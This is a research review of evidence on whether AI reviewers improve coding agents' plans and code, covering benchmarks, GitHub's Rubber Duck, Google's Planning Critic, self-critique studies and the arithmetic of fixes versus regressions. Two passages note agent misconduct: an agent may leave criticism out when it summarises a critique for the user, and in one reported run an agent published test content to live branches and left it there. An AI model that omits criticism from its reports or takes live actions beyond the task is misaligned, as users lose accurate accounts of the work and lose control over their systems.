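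Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 0.447 overall and 0.489 for finding deficiencies. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.468 for finding deficiencies and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.353. The effort setting mattered a lot for Opus, which scored only 0.275 for finding deficiencies at medium effort. Of the experts' items, 35.6% were not matched by any of the 23 combinations of model and setting.

The agents were worse at noticing omissions in a proposal than at noticing ambiguities, inconsistencies or designs that would not achieve their goal. Omissions made up 58.0% of the deficiencies the experts identified, but the agents found only 22.8% of these omissions on average. By subject, the agents did worst on the scope of the change, its rationale and high-level design decisions, where they found 11.1% of the deficiencies. They did better on narrower engineering questions. For example, Opus 5.5 found 65.0% of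 the deficiencies in the category that includes compatibility with earlier versions.

For the deficiencies they did find, agents proposed only 47% of the changes that the experts had agreed on. This is a reason for caution about review loops in which the reviewer rewrites the plan.

One of the Kubernetes proposals shows where the best agent succeeded and failed. Kubernetes assigns programs to a cluster of machines, and some jobs, such as training an AI model, make progress only when all their parts run at once. Suppose two jobs need four GPUs each and the cluster has only four. If each job gets two, both wait for the GPUs that the other holds. The proposal was meant to prevent this deadlock, but Kubernetes would still place a job's parts one at a time and hold their GPUs until the rest had places or a time limit expired. Each job could have its own time limit and could be divided into several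 groups of parts, but the proposal did not specify whether one group could start if another could not.

Opus found that the deadlock could still occur. Like the experts, it suggested removing the time limit from the applications' settings, but its only reason was that the proposal defined the limit poorly. The experts also worried that one job could hold scarce GPUs for a long time and block everyone else. Opus did not address whether one group could run without the others. It caught the flaw that follows from how the mechanism works, but missed concerns about how people share a cluster and what they expect from their jobs.

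An agent can score low without having overlooked a mistake. The Kubernetes experts decided that groups should run independently, but another team could reasonably have decided the opposite, and an agent can't always predict such choices. The judges were also somewhat stricter than the two human reviewers, marking 22.4% of a sample of 852 items as matched, while the humans marked 27.7% and 32.3%. But the discussions are public and date from 2014 to 2025, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which would make the scores too high.

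### Which information does the reviewer need?

Detection rates vary so much partly because some flaws are visible in the text of the plan, some only in the code, and some only to a person who knows what the user wants.

In the rate-limit example, a reviewer can see from the revised plan alone that two servers could overwrite each other's counts. Farrag's experiment provides the most encouraging evidence on finding such flaws, at least when someone has planted them. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for written requirements. The general-purpose models tested missed defects much more often than they raised false alarms, and the results varied between runs of the same prompt. A review that finds no defects in the text is therefore weak evidence that the text is sound.

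A reviewer can find some flaws only by comparing several documents. *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of checking that a detailed design has not dropped anything from the earlier design it builds on. A reviewer that receives only the latest plan can't check this.

The plan never mentions the four servers, so a reviewer could find them only in the repository. Farrag's reviewers had no access to the code and all the agents in *SLR-Eval* did, so neither study shows how much that access helps. The best evidence on how often agents misunderstand existing code comes from their reasoning rather than their plans. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 400 runs of four open models on SWE-Bench Pro. They extracted about 191 factual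 claims per run from the models' reasoning and had another agent check each claim against the original repository, the task description and library documentation.

At least 9.6% of the claims were false. The rate was 13.5% for claims about existing code, 14.7% for claims that a particular fix would work, and 5.5% for claims about what the task required. Most of the false claims misstated how existing code behaves. In one run, the agent claimed that the code already handled the email field of every item, but it handled only the first two items. A reviewer who reads such a claim in a plan would have to open the file to find a reason to doubt it.

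The researchers traced 127 of the 188 incorrect patches to false claims. Yet only about one in 26 of the false claims in failed runs led to a traceable defect, and 96.7% of the successful runs also contained false claims. A plan reviewer that reports every factual error could therefore overwhelm the developer with corrections of harmless errors. It would do better to start with the claims the plan depends on, such as the number of servers. When Wang and colleagues corrected a harmful claim just before the agent submitted its work, the agent fixed the related defect in 89.0% of cases. Only 11.5% of these corrections made the whole task succeed, because other defects remained or the tests did not cover the corrected behaviour. They did not test whether correcting the claim before coding would help more.

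A reviewer can check a plan against what the user wants if this is written down, as it was in Farrag's conversations, and someone supplies the record. Few tools seem to require this. Farrag examined the documentation of eight tools for planning and design, seven of which describe a review step. Four direct the reviewer to the code, but only two explicitly give it the original requirements. Projects also record their preferences in old discussions. The agents in *SLR-Eval* made 36–65% of their tool calls to inspect code and only 6–16% to consult earlier proposals and discussions. Hamblin and colleagues suspect that more attention to this history would help with high-level decisions, but they did not test this.

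Sometimes a plan depends on something the user has never specified, such as who counts as a customer in the rate-limit example, and no document or file contains the answer. These studies score reviewers on naming known flaws, so none measures how often a reviewer notices such a gap and asks about it. Farrag proposes that reviewers label each finding with the material needed to verify it, such as two passages in the draft, a decision in the conversation, or a claim and the file it describes. A label for questions that only the developer can answer would be a useful addition.

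## Do tasks succeed more often when the plan has been reviewed?

GitHub and Google have both built plan review into their coding agents and report that it helps, but neither has published enough to show how much. Academic studies describe their methods more fully, though most test plans for tasks other than programming.

### GitHub's Rubber Duck

GitHub introduced Rubber Duck, a read-only critic, in April 2026 as an experimental feature of Copilot CLI. The name comes from programmers' habit of explaining a problem to a rubber duck until they notice the mistake.

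The main agent decides when to call the critic. GitHub intends it to do so after drafting a plan, after a complex piece of coding, and after writing tests but before running them. The agent can also ask for a critique when stuck, and it typically skips the review for small changes. GitHub expects the biggest benefit from reviewing plans.

At launch, Rubber Duck worked only in sessions that used a Claude model, with GPT-5.4 as the reviewer. GitHub later added a Claude reviewer for GPT sessions and let Claude sessions use the newer GPT-5.5. In June 2026, GitHub made the feature generally available, and users can now call it with the command /rubber-duck or by typing "Rubber duck your plan." According to GitHub, Copilot then summarises the critique for the user, who may not notice if the agent leaves out some of the criticism it received.

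### How much did Rubber Duck help?

GitHub tested Rubber Duck on SWE-Bench Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent and GPT-5.4 as the reviewer. The pair closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. The calculation is:

share of the gap closed = (pair's score − Sonnet's score) ÷ (Opus's score − Sonnet's score)

GitHub did not publish the three scores, so the size of the gain is unknown. If Sonnet solved 50% of the tasks, for example, the reviewer would have added about 3 percentage points with Opus at 54%, or about 7.5 with Opus at 60%. Anthropic's figures can't fill in the missing scores, because it reported no SWE-Bench Pro results for either model, according to Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*. On some benchmarks, Sonnet and Opus score about the same, so there is no gap for a reviewer to close. Microsoft's *Bug Fixing*,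 a leaderboard for repairs to business software, lists Sonnet 4.6 at 67.3% and Opus 4.6 at 66.9% when both run in Copilot.

When the gap is small, chance can also greatly change the share of it that the reviewer closes. Suppose the gap is 4 points and the reviewer adds 3, which closes 75% of it. If the pair had scored one point lower, the share would be 50%, and if it had scored one point higher, the share would be 100%. GitHub gave no margin of error for the 74.7%. In a later comparison of coding tools, GitHub ran each combination of agent and model at least five times on Terminal-Bench and stressed how much the scores varied between runs.

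On problems that involved at least three files and would normally take at least 70 steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone, and on the hardest problems "identified across three trials", it scored 4.8% higher. If these are percentage points, the gain over the whole benchmark was probably below 3.8 points, since GitHub found that Rubber Duck tends to help more with difficult problems. The gap between Sonnet and Opus would then be about 5 points at most. If they are relative increases, the gains are smaller still. For example, a 3.8% increase on a score of 40% is about 1.5 points.

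GitHub also doesn't explain how it identified the hardest problems. If it chose the ones Sonnet had failed in those same trials, some of the 4.8% would have appeared without a reviewer, because a second attempt at a failed problem sometimes succeeds by luck.

GitHub now claims that this kind of review produces better results than any single model alone. The April test doesn't show that, because Opus alone still scored higher than the pair. GitHub also left out GPT-5.4's score as the main agent. If GPT-5.4 alone would have beaten the pair, developers would have done better to let it write the code.

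### Was it the plan review that helped?

Even with all the scores, the test could not show what plan review contributed, because Rubber Duck could also review code and tests. GitHub gives three examples of problems it caught but doesn't say at which stage. In the first, a proposed scheduler would have started and exited immediately without running any jobs. A reviewer could well have noticed this in a plan. In the second, a loop kept overwriting the same entry, so three of four search categories silently disappeared from every query. Few plans are detailed enough to reveal a coding slip like this. In the third, new code stopped storing a value that three other files still read. A reviewer might have caught this in a plan that mentioned the stored value, if the reviewer had searched for other uses of it.

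GitHub reported no test with a second Claude model as the reviewer, so the gain may have come from a fresh look at the work and not from a different model family. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a similar setup within one family, in which Sonnet 4.6 does the work and can consult Opus 4.6, which replies with a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. Sonnet scored 2.7 points higher with the adviser on SWE-bench Multilingual, averaged over five runs of 300 problems, and the cost per task fell by 11.9%. The runs with the adviser also used a special prompt and had extended thinking turned off, so the adviser wasn't the only difference. The two companies used different benchmarks, so their gains can't be compared directly, but a stronger model from the same family can apparently help too.

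The gain from any reviewer also depends on how often the agent fails without one. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared five critics that assess an agent's actions or patches, not its plans. On a corrected 100-task sample of SWE-Bench Pro, the agent, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 75.3% of tasks without a critic and 77.3–79.3% with one. On DeepSWE, a harder benchmark of long engineering tasks, its score rose from 32.4% to 36.6–41.3%. A much weaker agent solved no DeepSWE tasks with or without *Opera*'s own critic. Rubber Duck's result for Sonnet 4.6 may therefore not carry over to newer agents or to other kinds of work.

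### Google's Planning Critic

Google's test comes closer to measuring plan review, because the Planning Critic in Jules reviews only plans. Google introduced it in January 2026 for plans that no person has to approve. Google reported that the critic reduced task failure rates by 9.5% and made the planning phase slightly longer.

The 9.5% reduction in failures could be relative or absolute. Suppose 40% of tasks failed before the change. If the reduction is relative, the new failure rate is 40% × (1 − 0.095) = 36.2%, so about 4 more tasks in 100 succeed with the critic. If it is an absolute reduction of 9.5 percentage points, the new rate is 30.5%, and between 9 and 10 more succeed. Google doesn't specify which it means in its announcement or give a starting failure rate. Such a phrase usually means a relative reduction, which is also the more cautious reading.

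Google also doesn't define a failed task, give the number of tasks, or say whether they came from users or a benchmark. If Google compared failure rates before and after the launch, other changes to Jules could have contributed to the difference. Randomly assigning tasks to run with or without the critic would have ruled this out.

Jules already had a critic that reviewed finished code. Google's *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* describes how it examined each completed change, and mentions running it before planning as a future possibility. Google doesn't confirm that this critic was still active in January. If it was, the 9.5% would be what plan review added on top of code review, which would be more useful to know than a comparison with no review at all.

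### Debating a plan for a bug fix

*SWE-Debate* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an academic experiment on real bugs, gives a rough idea of what criticism of a plan can add. Several agents debate how to fix a bug before another agent writes the patch.

1. Software maps how the parts of the program depend on each other, and a language model uses this map to trace several routes by which the fault could spread.
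2. The agents rank these routes and vote for the most promising one.
3. Each agent proposes a plan for changing the code along that route.
4. Each agent reads the other plans, criticises them and refines its own.
5. A final agent combines the refined plans into one, which guides the search for a patch.

One of the bugs was in Django, a Python framework for building websites. When programmers replaced a certain method with their own version, Django overwrote it. An agent working alone focused on the method itself. In the debate, a rival agent argued for changing the code that registers each field, where the overwriting happened, and this was the right place for the fix.

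The full system solved 41.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 37.2% without the debate between agents and 35.4% without the plan for the edits. The debate therefore added 4.2 points, or 21 tasks, but random variation could account for much of a difference this size. The debate also helped to choose where to look for the fault, so not all of the gain came from criticising plans. Agents that can compare rival plans have an advantage over a reviewer that sees only one.

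### Original and revised plans compared

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of revising a plan, but not for programming tasks. It used 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, which tests assistants that call software tools during a conversation, and 200 from τ²-bench, in which an agent has to resolve a request while the user can also take actions.

A model wrote a plan for each task and carried it out. In a separate run, it started with the same plan, received one critique from Gemini 3 Pro, revised the plan and carried out the new version. Everything else stayed the same. ToolSandbox scores out of 100 how closely the agent's actions match the expected ones, while τ²-bench gives a reward that averages between 0 and 1.

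| Test and model | No plan | Original plan | Revised plan | Gain from revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox: GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 4.1 |
| ToolSandbox: Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 5.5 |
| ToolSandbox: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 3.4 |
| τ²-bench: GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| τ²-bench: Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| τ²-bench: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

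The revised plan did better than the original in all six comparisons. On ToolSandbox, revising the plan helped more than having the original plan did, and with Qwen the original plan did slightly worse than no plan.

However, this critic had more help than a reviewer normally gets. It worked from a rubric of six kinds of error, such as violated constraints and steps in an impossible order. It also seems to have had access to information about the correct solution. Sun and colleagues gave it an "anti-leak instruction" and note that the model revising the plan had no access to "hidden supervision". A critic with access to the answer can steer the revision towards it without stating it. This matters most on ToolSandbox, where the score depends on matching the expected actions.

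The judged quality of the plans also improved far more than the task results did. On τ²-bench, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans that the judge considered correct rose from 43.0% to 83.5%, but the average reward rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. This fits the weak link that Oota and colleagues found between judged plan quality and success.

Sun and colleagues also tested how much the rubric and the separate critic each contributed, this time without carrying out the plans. The table shows the average percentage-point change, across six open models, in the share of complete plans that the judge considered correct.

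| Who criticised the plan | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote it | +3.4 | +21.7 |
| A separate critic | +14.8 | +30.8 |

Models that reviewed their own plans with the rubric improved them more than a separate critic did without it. But the benchmark classifies errors with the same rubric, so the models may have partly learned from it what the judge would look for. In tasks where the models chose only their next one to three actions, self-review lowered scores by 5 points with the rubric and 8 without it, while a separate critic raised them by about 4 points either way. Sun and colleagues suggest that self-review leads models to change decisions that were already sound.

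### Can a model correct its own plan?

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2023 about whether reviewing a plan makes a task more likely to succeed. Much of the evidence comes from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a model rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Software can check every move, so researchers don't need a model to judge whether the plan works.

Early results were discouraging, and *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of them. Valmeekam and colleagues found in 2023 that self-critique improved Blocksworld plans only modestly, because the model approved many bad ones. Huang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. Stechly and colleagues found the same year that self-critique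 raised the success rate from 40% to 55%, but feedback from an exact checker raised it to 87%. When they disguised the names of the actions and objects, the success rate was 4% without self-critique and 0% with it.

Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, then got much better results with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model wrote a plan, criticised it and tried again, up to ten times, until it judged the plan correct. Its success rate on Blocksworld rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. When the model criticised each plan five times and took a majority vote, the rate reached 89.3%, close to the 91.5% achieved with an exact checker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gains on harder puzzles were often smaller. In the harder version of a game about finding keys and crossing rooms, self-critique raised the rate only from 39.7% to 43.5%, an increase that could be due to chance.

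Most of the improvement from self-critique depended on the instructions to the critic. For each move, the model had to look up the conditions for making it, check that they held, and write out the resulting position. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of these instructions one after another, using a version of the puzzle with up to seven blocks. With the full instructions, ten rounds of self-critique raised the success rate from about 56% to 79.5%. The final rate fell to 74.4% without the rules of the puzzle, and to 64.0% without the three-part procedure as well. When the prompt no longer told the critic to verify each action, the rate was 57.5%, so self-critique had achieved almost nothing. False approvals remained the most common mistake, and false rejections were very rare.

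A reviewer of a coding plan never receives a complete list of rules like this. The closest equivalent is probably to go through the plan step by step, find what each step relies on and open the relevant file. In the rate-limit example, a reviewer who did this would open the deployment file, but one asked only to look for problems might not.

### A stricter test in October 2026

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) reports much worse results from models reviewing their own work. The researchers wrote 40 solvable and 10 unsolvable tasks, including Blocksworld puzzles, deliveries, hospital bed assignments and the distribution of traffic among servers. The models saw a description in ordinary language, while software checked every action against exact rules.

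In one set of tests, the model wrote a complete plan, and in some runs it then reviewed its own plan for up to three rounds. In the other, it acted one step at a time, and a second call to the same model could reject each proposed action before it took effect. The table shows the percentage of solvable tasks that each model completed.

| Model | Complete plan | Complete plan with self-review | Step by step | Step by step with a critic |
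|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 57.5 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 32.5 |

Self-review helped one model and harmed two, and the critic helped none. The agent needed the critic's approval to proceed, and each rejection used up one of the agent's limited turns. The agent ran out of turns in 15.0% of the solvable tasks with the critic, compared with 0.6% without it. Even with the critic, about two-thirds of the attempts ended with an impossible action.

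The study also tested other prompting methods, but none produced a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This correction sets a stricter threshold because a study that makes many comparisons will find some apparent gains by luck. With only 40 tasks, a gain had to reach at least 25 points for complete plans, or 22.5 points for step-by-step work, to meet that threshold. The study therefore could not have detected a reviewer that helped solve four more tasks in every hundred. However, the average changes were −0.6 points for self-review and −3.8 for the critic, so there was no sign of a smaller benefit either.

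These results conflict less with Bohnet's than they seem to. Under every prompting method, between 46% and 64% of the complete plans contained an action that was impossible at that point. Bohnet's critic checked for this mistake, but Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues limited the self-review to unknown names, wrong arguments and formatting errors, because earlier work had found models unreliable at judging anything deeper. Their step-by-step critic could flag an impossible action but could not look up the current state of the task, so it relied on the same history as the agent. Both studies used models from 2024 or early 2025 that were not trained for long reasoning, and newer models may well check plans better.

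### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested whether having a reviewer check a coding agent's plan, with everything else kept the same, affects how the resulting code does on hidden tests. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of making coding agents check their work. These included instructions at the start, reminders during the task, checks at the end and review by a separate critic, but none involved reviewing a plan before coding began.

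The experiment would start with an agent writing one plan for each task. The researchers would save the session at that point and continue it in five different ways:

- The agent carries out the plan as it is.
- The agent reconsiders the plan without any outside comments, then carries it out.
- A fresh session of the same model reviews the plan, and the agent revises it.
- A model from another family reviews the plan, and the agent revises it.
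- The agent carries out the original plan, and the model from the other family reviews the finished code instead.

Comparing the second and third versions would show whether a reviewer adds anything beyond the agent's own second look. Comparing the third and fourth would show the effect of a different model family, provided that the two reviewers were similarly capable and saw the same material. The fifth would show whether the same effort is better spent on the code.

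Saving the session matters because small early differences can send an agent in a completely different direction. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *Steer, Don't Solve*, where they tested critics that advise an agent every five or ten steps. Each run with a critic began with the same first few steps as the run without one, so the critic could influence only the later steps.

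The experiment would need to be fairly large. If review produced seven fixes and three regressions per 100 tasks, a net gain of four points, the researchers would need about 480 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With 12 fixes and eight regressions, the net gain would be the same, but they would need about 970 tasks. The results could easily vary that much, because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on another.

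GitHub could answer part of the question with much less work. It could repeat its April test with Rubber Duck reviewing only plans, add a Claude reviewer for comparison, and publish the scores.

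## Does a second model's review improve finished code?

Several groups have measured the effect of reviewing finished code. Their results apply to plans only by analogy, because a code reviewer can read the actual program and sometimes run it. The results are still useful because these groups counted what reviews broke as well as what they fixed, and a reviewer can also make a plan worse.

### When Claude and GPT-5.5 reviewed each other

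*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, all published after both models' training data ended. Each model wrote drafts alone, then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's.

The reviewer received the problem and the draft but could not run any code. It was told to look for bugs, missing edge cases and inefficiencies, then return a complete program, or the original if it was already correct. Hidden tests checked the result. Xiang and colleagues call it self-review when the same model wrote and reviewed the draft, but the reviewer saw only the problem and the draft, so this was closer to fresh-session review.

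| Writer | Reviewer | Tasks solved | Fixes | Regressions | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 | 39 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112 s |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 68 s |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118 s |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 136 s |

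GPT-5.5's drafts improved after review by either model. Claude's drafts did not improve after Claude's review and got worse after GPT-5.5's. Both gains and the loss remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, the loss only barely (p = 0.046).

No setup with a reviewer beat Claude working alone, and Claude alone cost about half as much as GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer. A developer with access to both models would have done best to have Claude write the code without a review.

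Some of the fixes had little to do with programming. In one case that Xiang and colleagues inspected, Claude fixed a GPT-5.5 solution by removing formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading the code. They don't report how many of the 26 fixes were like this. An agent that runs its own code would normally notice such a problem, so the gain of 18.1 percentage points may overstate what review adds in ordinary work.

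Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already done much of the checking itself. It spent more than twice as long on each draft as GPT-5.5 did, which would leave a reviewer fewer mistakes to find. They think GPT-5.5 tended to discard a draft's structure and start again when it was unsure about the draft. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding the median of a moving window with a different data structure, and the new program failed. Helpful reviews more often kept the draft's structure and repaired one detail.

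This explanation rests on a handful of cases, and one of them is evidence against it, because GPT-5.5 fixed a Claude draft by replacing its whole approach. Nobody counted the rewrites, and the prompt may well have encouraged them, since it asked about inefficiencies as well as bugs and every review had to end with a full program. The reviewer never had to decide separately whether the draft needed changing.

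### When does review do more harm than good?

Three numbers determine the effect of a review on the pass rate. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the writer solves alone, *f* the share of its failures that the review fixes, and *r* the share of its passes that the review breaks. The review adds (1 − *p*) × *f* to the pass rate and takes away *p* × *r*, so:

change in pass rate = (1 − *p*)*f* − *pr*

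GPT-5.5 alone solved 83 tasks and failed 33. Claude's review fixed 26 of the 33 failures and broke 5 of the 83 passes:

0.284 × 0.788 − 0.716 × 0.060 = +0.181, or 18.1 points

Claude alone solved 106 tasks and failed 10. GPT-5.5's review fixed 3 of the 10 failures and broke 13 of the 106 passes:

0.086 × 0.300 − 0.914 × 0.1226 = −0.086, or −8.6 points

When the model writing the code is strong, most of its drafts already pass, so a reviewer has more chances to break working code than to fix failures. Review helps only if *f* ÷ *r* is greater than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *f* is the share of failures the reviewer fixes, *r* is the share of passes it breaks, and *p* is the share of drafts that pass before review. That threshold is about 2.5 for GPT-5.5's drafts and 10.6 for Claude's. A reviewer that fixes 3 of Claude's 10 failures does more harm than good if it breaks more than 3 of the 106 passes.

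But Claude's high pass rate explains only a small part of the loss. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, it fixed 21 of 33 failures and broke 6 of 83 passes. At those rates, its review would have lowered Claude's score by about 1 point. The other 7 or 8 points came from GPT-5.5 fixing a smaller share of Claude's failures and breaking a larger share of Claude's passes. A strong writer's few mistakes are probably harder to find, although Claude's ten failures are too few to estimate *f* reliably.

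Harsher instructions tend to raise *f* and *r* together. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the same two rates for models reconsidering their own answers to maths, general-knowledge and reading questions. When simply asked the same question again, Llama 3 8B, a small model, corrected 29.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 9.1% of its right ones. A prompt that pushed it to find errors raised these figures to 48.7% and 32.2%, while a prompt that stressed confidence lowered them to 14.6% and 3.8%.

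At those rates, the error-finding prompt would raise accuracy by about 8 points for a writer that is right half the time and lower it by 24 points for one that is right 90% of the time. Current models are much better at reviewing, but a team that tells its reviewer to be ruthless faces the same tradeoff.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the two rates stay constant over repeated rounds, each round moves the pass rate closer to a fixed level. That level is *f* ÷ (*f* + *r*), whatever the first draft's pass rate. It is 93% for Claude reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts and 71% for GPT-5.5 reviewing Claude's. At constant rates, a second round of GPT-5.5's review would have lowered Claude's score from 82.8% to about 78%. In practice the rates change as the easy mistakes disappear, so these figures are only illustrations. Still, allowing a poor reviewer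 five or eight rounds may make the work worse.

### A critic that can run the code

Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a coding agent's normal work. They tested the 17 ways of checking mentioned earlier on seven coding models, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. They used about 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts per task.

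Four of the designs used a separate critic, always Qwen3.7-Plus, which is cheaper than most of the models it reviewed. The critic started in a fresh session after the agent had finished. It could run the program and write throwaway tests, but it could not change the agent's files. Its instructions were to rely only on results it had observed, to explain each gap and how to close it, and not to tell the agent to rewrite working code. The agent then revised its work once.

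The designs differed in what the critic received and where it looked for problems. The table shows the average gains in percentage points. Without a critic, the agents solved about 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench tasks.

| What the critic received | Where it started | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and changes | The task's requirements | +6.9 | +6.6 |
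| Task and changes | The requirements and the agent's claims | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Task, changes and full session | The task's requirements | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Task, changes and full session | The requirements and the agent's claims | +8.4 | +6.1 |

With a critic, the total cost, including revisions, was 13% to 25% higher on Terminal-Bench and at most 4% higher on SWE-bench Verified.

Running the code let the critic try cases the agent had overlooked. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern to extract dates from log lines that also contain an IP address. The agent's own tests passed, but the critic tried a line with the date before the address, and the pattern missed the date. In another, Qwen3.7-Max translated a COBOL program into Python. The critic tried a transaction that pushed an account balance below zero, and the Python version wrote a minus sign that made the record one character too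 long. Both agents corrected their mistakes and passed.

The average gain on SWE-bench Verified depends heavily on Kimi-K2.7-Code, which improved by 13.8 to 20.7 points. Without Kimi, the four averages would range from 1.9 to 4.8 points.

A few models did worse with some critic designs. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi lost 1.2 points with one design. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4-Flash lost 3.4 points with one design and 2.3 with another, while GLM-5.2 lost 3.4 and Qwen3.7-Max lost 1.1, each with one design. Each loss amounts to no more than three attempts out of roughly 90, so chance could explain them.

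More review raised the average score on Terminal-Bench slightly, from 62.7% with one round to 65.6% with two and 66.1% with four. Four critics working separately in a single round reached 65.8% and cost less than four rounds, because the agent revised its work only once. The effect again varied by model. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

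### Was a separate critic better than self-checking?

In the other 13 designs, the agent checked its own work. The table shows the range of average gains for each approach.

| Approach | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Self-check at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
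| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

In the most effective self-check, the software told the agent that an automated check had found its work incomplete, although there had been no such check, and the agent kept looking for problems. This raised scores by 6.0 and 6.2 points, nearly matching the best critic on SWE-bench Verified. But the designs that rejected the agent's work like this cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as no check. The critic was cheaper partly because of the choice of model, since output from Qwen3.7-Plus costs less than a quarter as much as output from Qwen3.7-Max.

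Self-checks at the end also lowered accuracy more often than critics did. Each design produced one result per model and benchmark, and accuracy fell in 27 of the 112 results for these self-checks, compared with 5 of 56 for the critics. DeepSeek V4-Flash lost 10.7 points on Terminal-Bench when prompted to run and check its work. Kimi lost accuracy on that benchmark under six of the eight designs. In one run, it tested a website deployment by publishing test content to the live branches, left the content there and failed the task. A critic that cannot change the agent's files is less likely to cause this kind of damage.

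Some agents may need little more than a reminder to check their own work. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen3.7-Max gained 15.5 points from one self-check and between 10.7 and 19.0 points from the critics. Qwen3.8-Max gained at most 13.3 points from either.

### Why did GPT-5.5's review do harm?

In both experiments, review helped weaker writers. GPT-5.5 solved 71.6% of its tasks alone and improved with review, as did most of the agents in the other experiment. Review made Claude's drafts worse, however, and that result needs explaining.

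Claude had less room to improve. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks of varied difficulty to observe both gains and losses. At an average pass rate of 55%, a reviewer helps if *f* is more than about 1.2 times *r*. It isn't known whether their critic would also have helped an agent that already solved 91% of its tasks. But having little room to improve can only make the gain small, and the score can't fall unless the reviewer breaks working programs.

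A reviewer may break fewer working programs if it can choose not to change them. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models judge short Python and Java programs, explain each rejection and propose a fix. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of the fixes passed the tests, and 85.1% passed the strictest tests. When they rejected a program labelled correct, 17.5% of their edits failed the tests or did not run. That share rose to 28.9% after Farrag excluded programs that turned out to have real defects.

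With those defective programs excluded, the models rejected 5.9% of the correct programs. Automatically applying every proposed edit would have broken roughly 1.7% of the correct programs (0.059 × 0.289). By comparison, GPT-5.5 broke 12.3% of Claude's working drafts. The comparison is rough because Farrag's programs were simpler, but his reviewers also had to accept or reject each program before proposing a fix. Xiang and colleagues recommend testing a similar change to their prompt, in which the reviewer first decides whether to intervene. The section "Can a reviewer tell sound work from flawed work?" covers the accept-or-reject decision.

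Running the code probably helped the critic too, but a run helps only if it tests the point in dispute. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's patch that was meant to make Django reject any value other than true or false. The patch looked right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the new check still let 1 through. A reviewer could easily miss this when reading the patch, but a test with the number 1 would reveal it.

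Guo and colleagues gave six older or smaller models different kinds of evidence about patches written by GPT-5.4. With the official test results, five of the six caught more defects and rejected fewer sound patches than with an organised but unchecked summary. Two of them judged all 122 patches correctly. These results are a best case because the same tests decided which patches counted as correct.

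The unchecked summary itself made the reviewers more likely to reject both defective and sound patches. In a small trial set, GPT-4.1 with the summary caught 91% of the defects but also rejected 86% of the acceptable patches. Automatic checks did not solve the problem either. When the researchers replaced the official tests with error-checking software and newly written tests, the process caught 76% of the defects in GPT-5.4's patches but rejected 66% of the sound ones.

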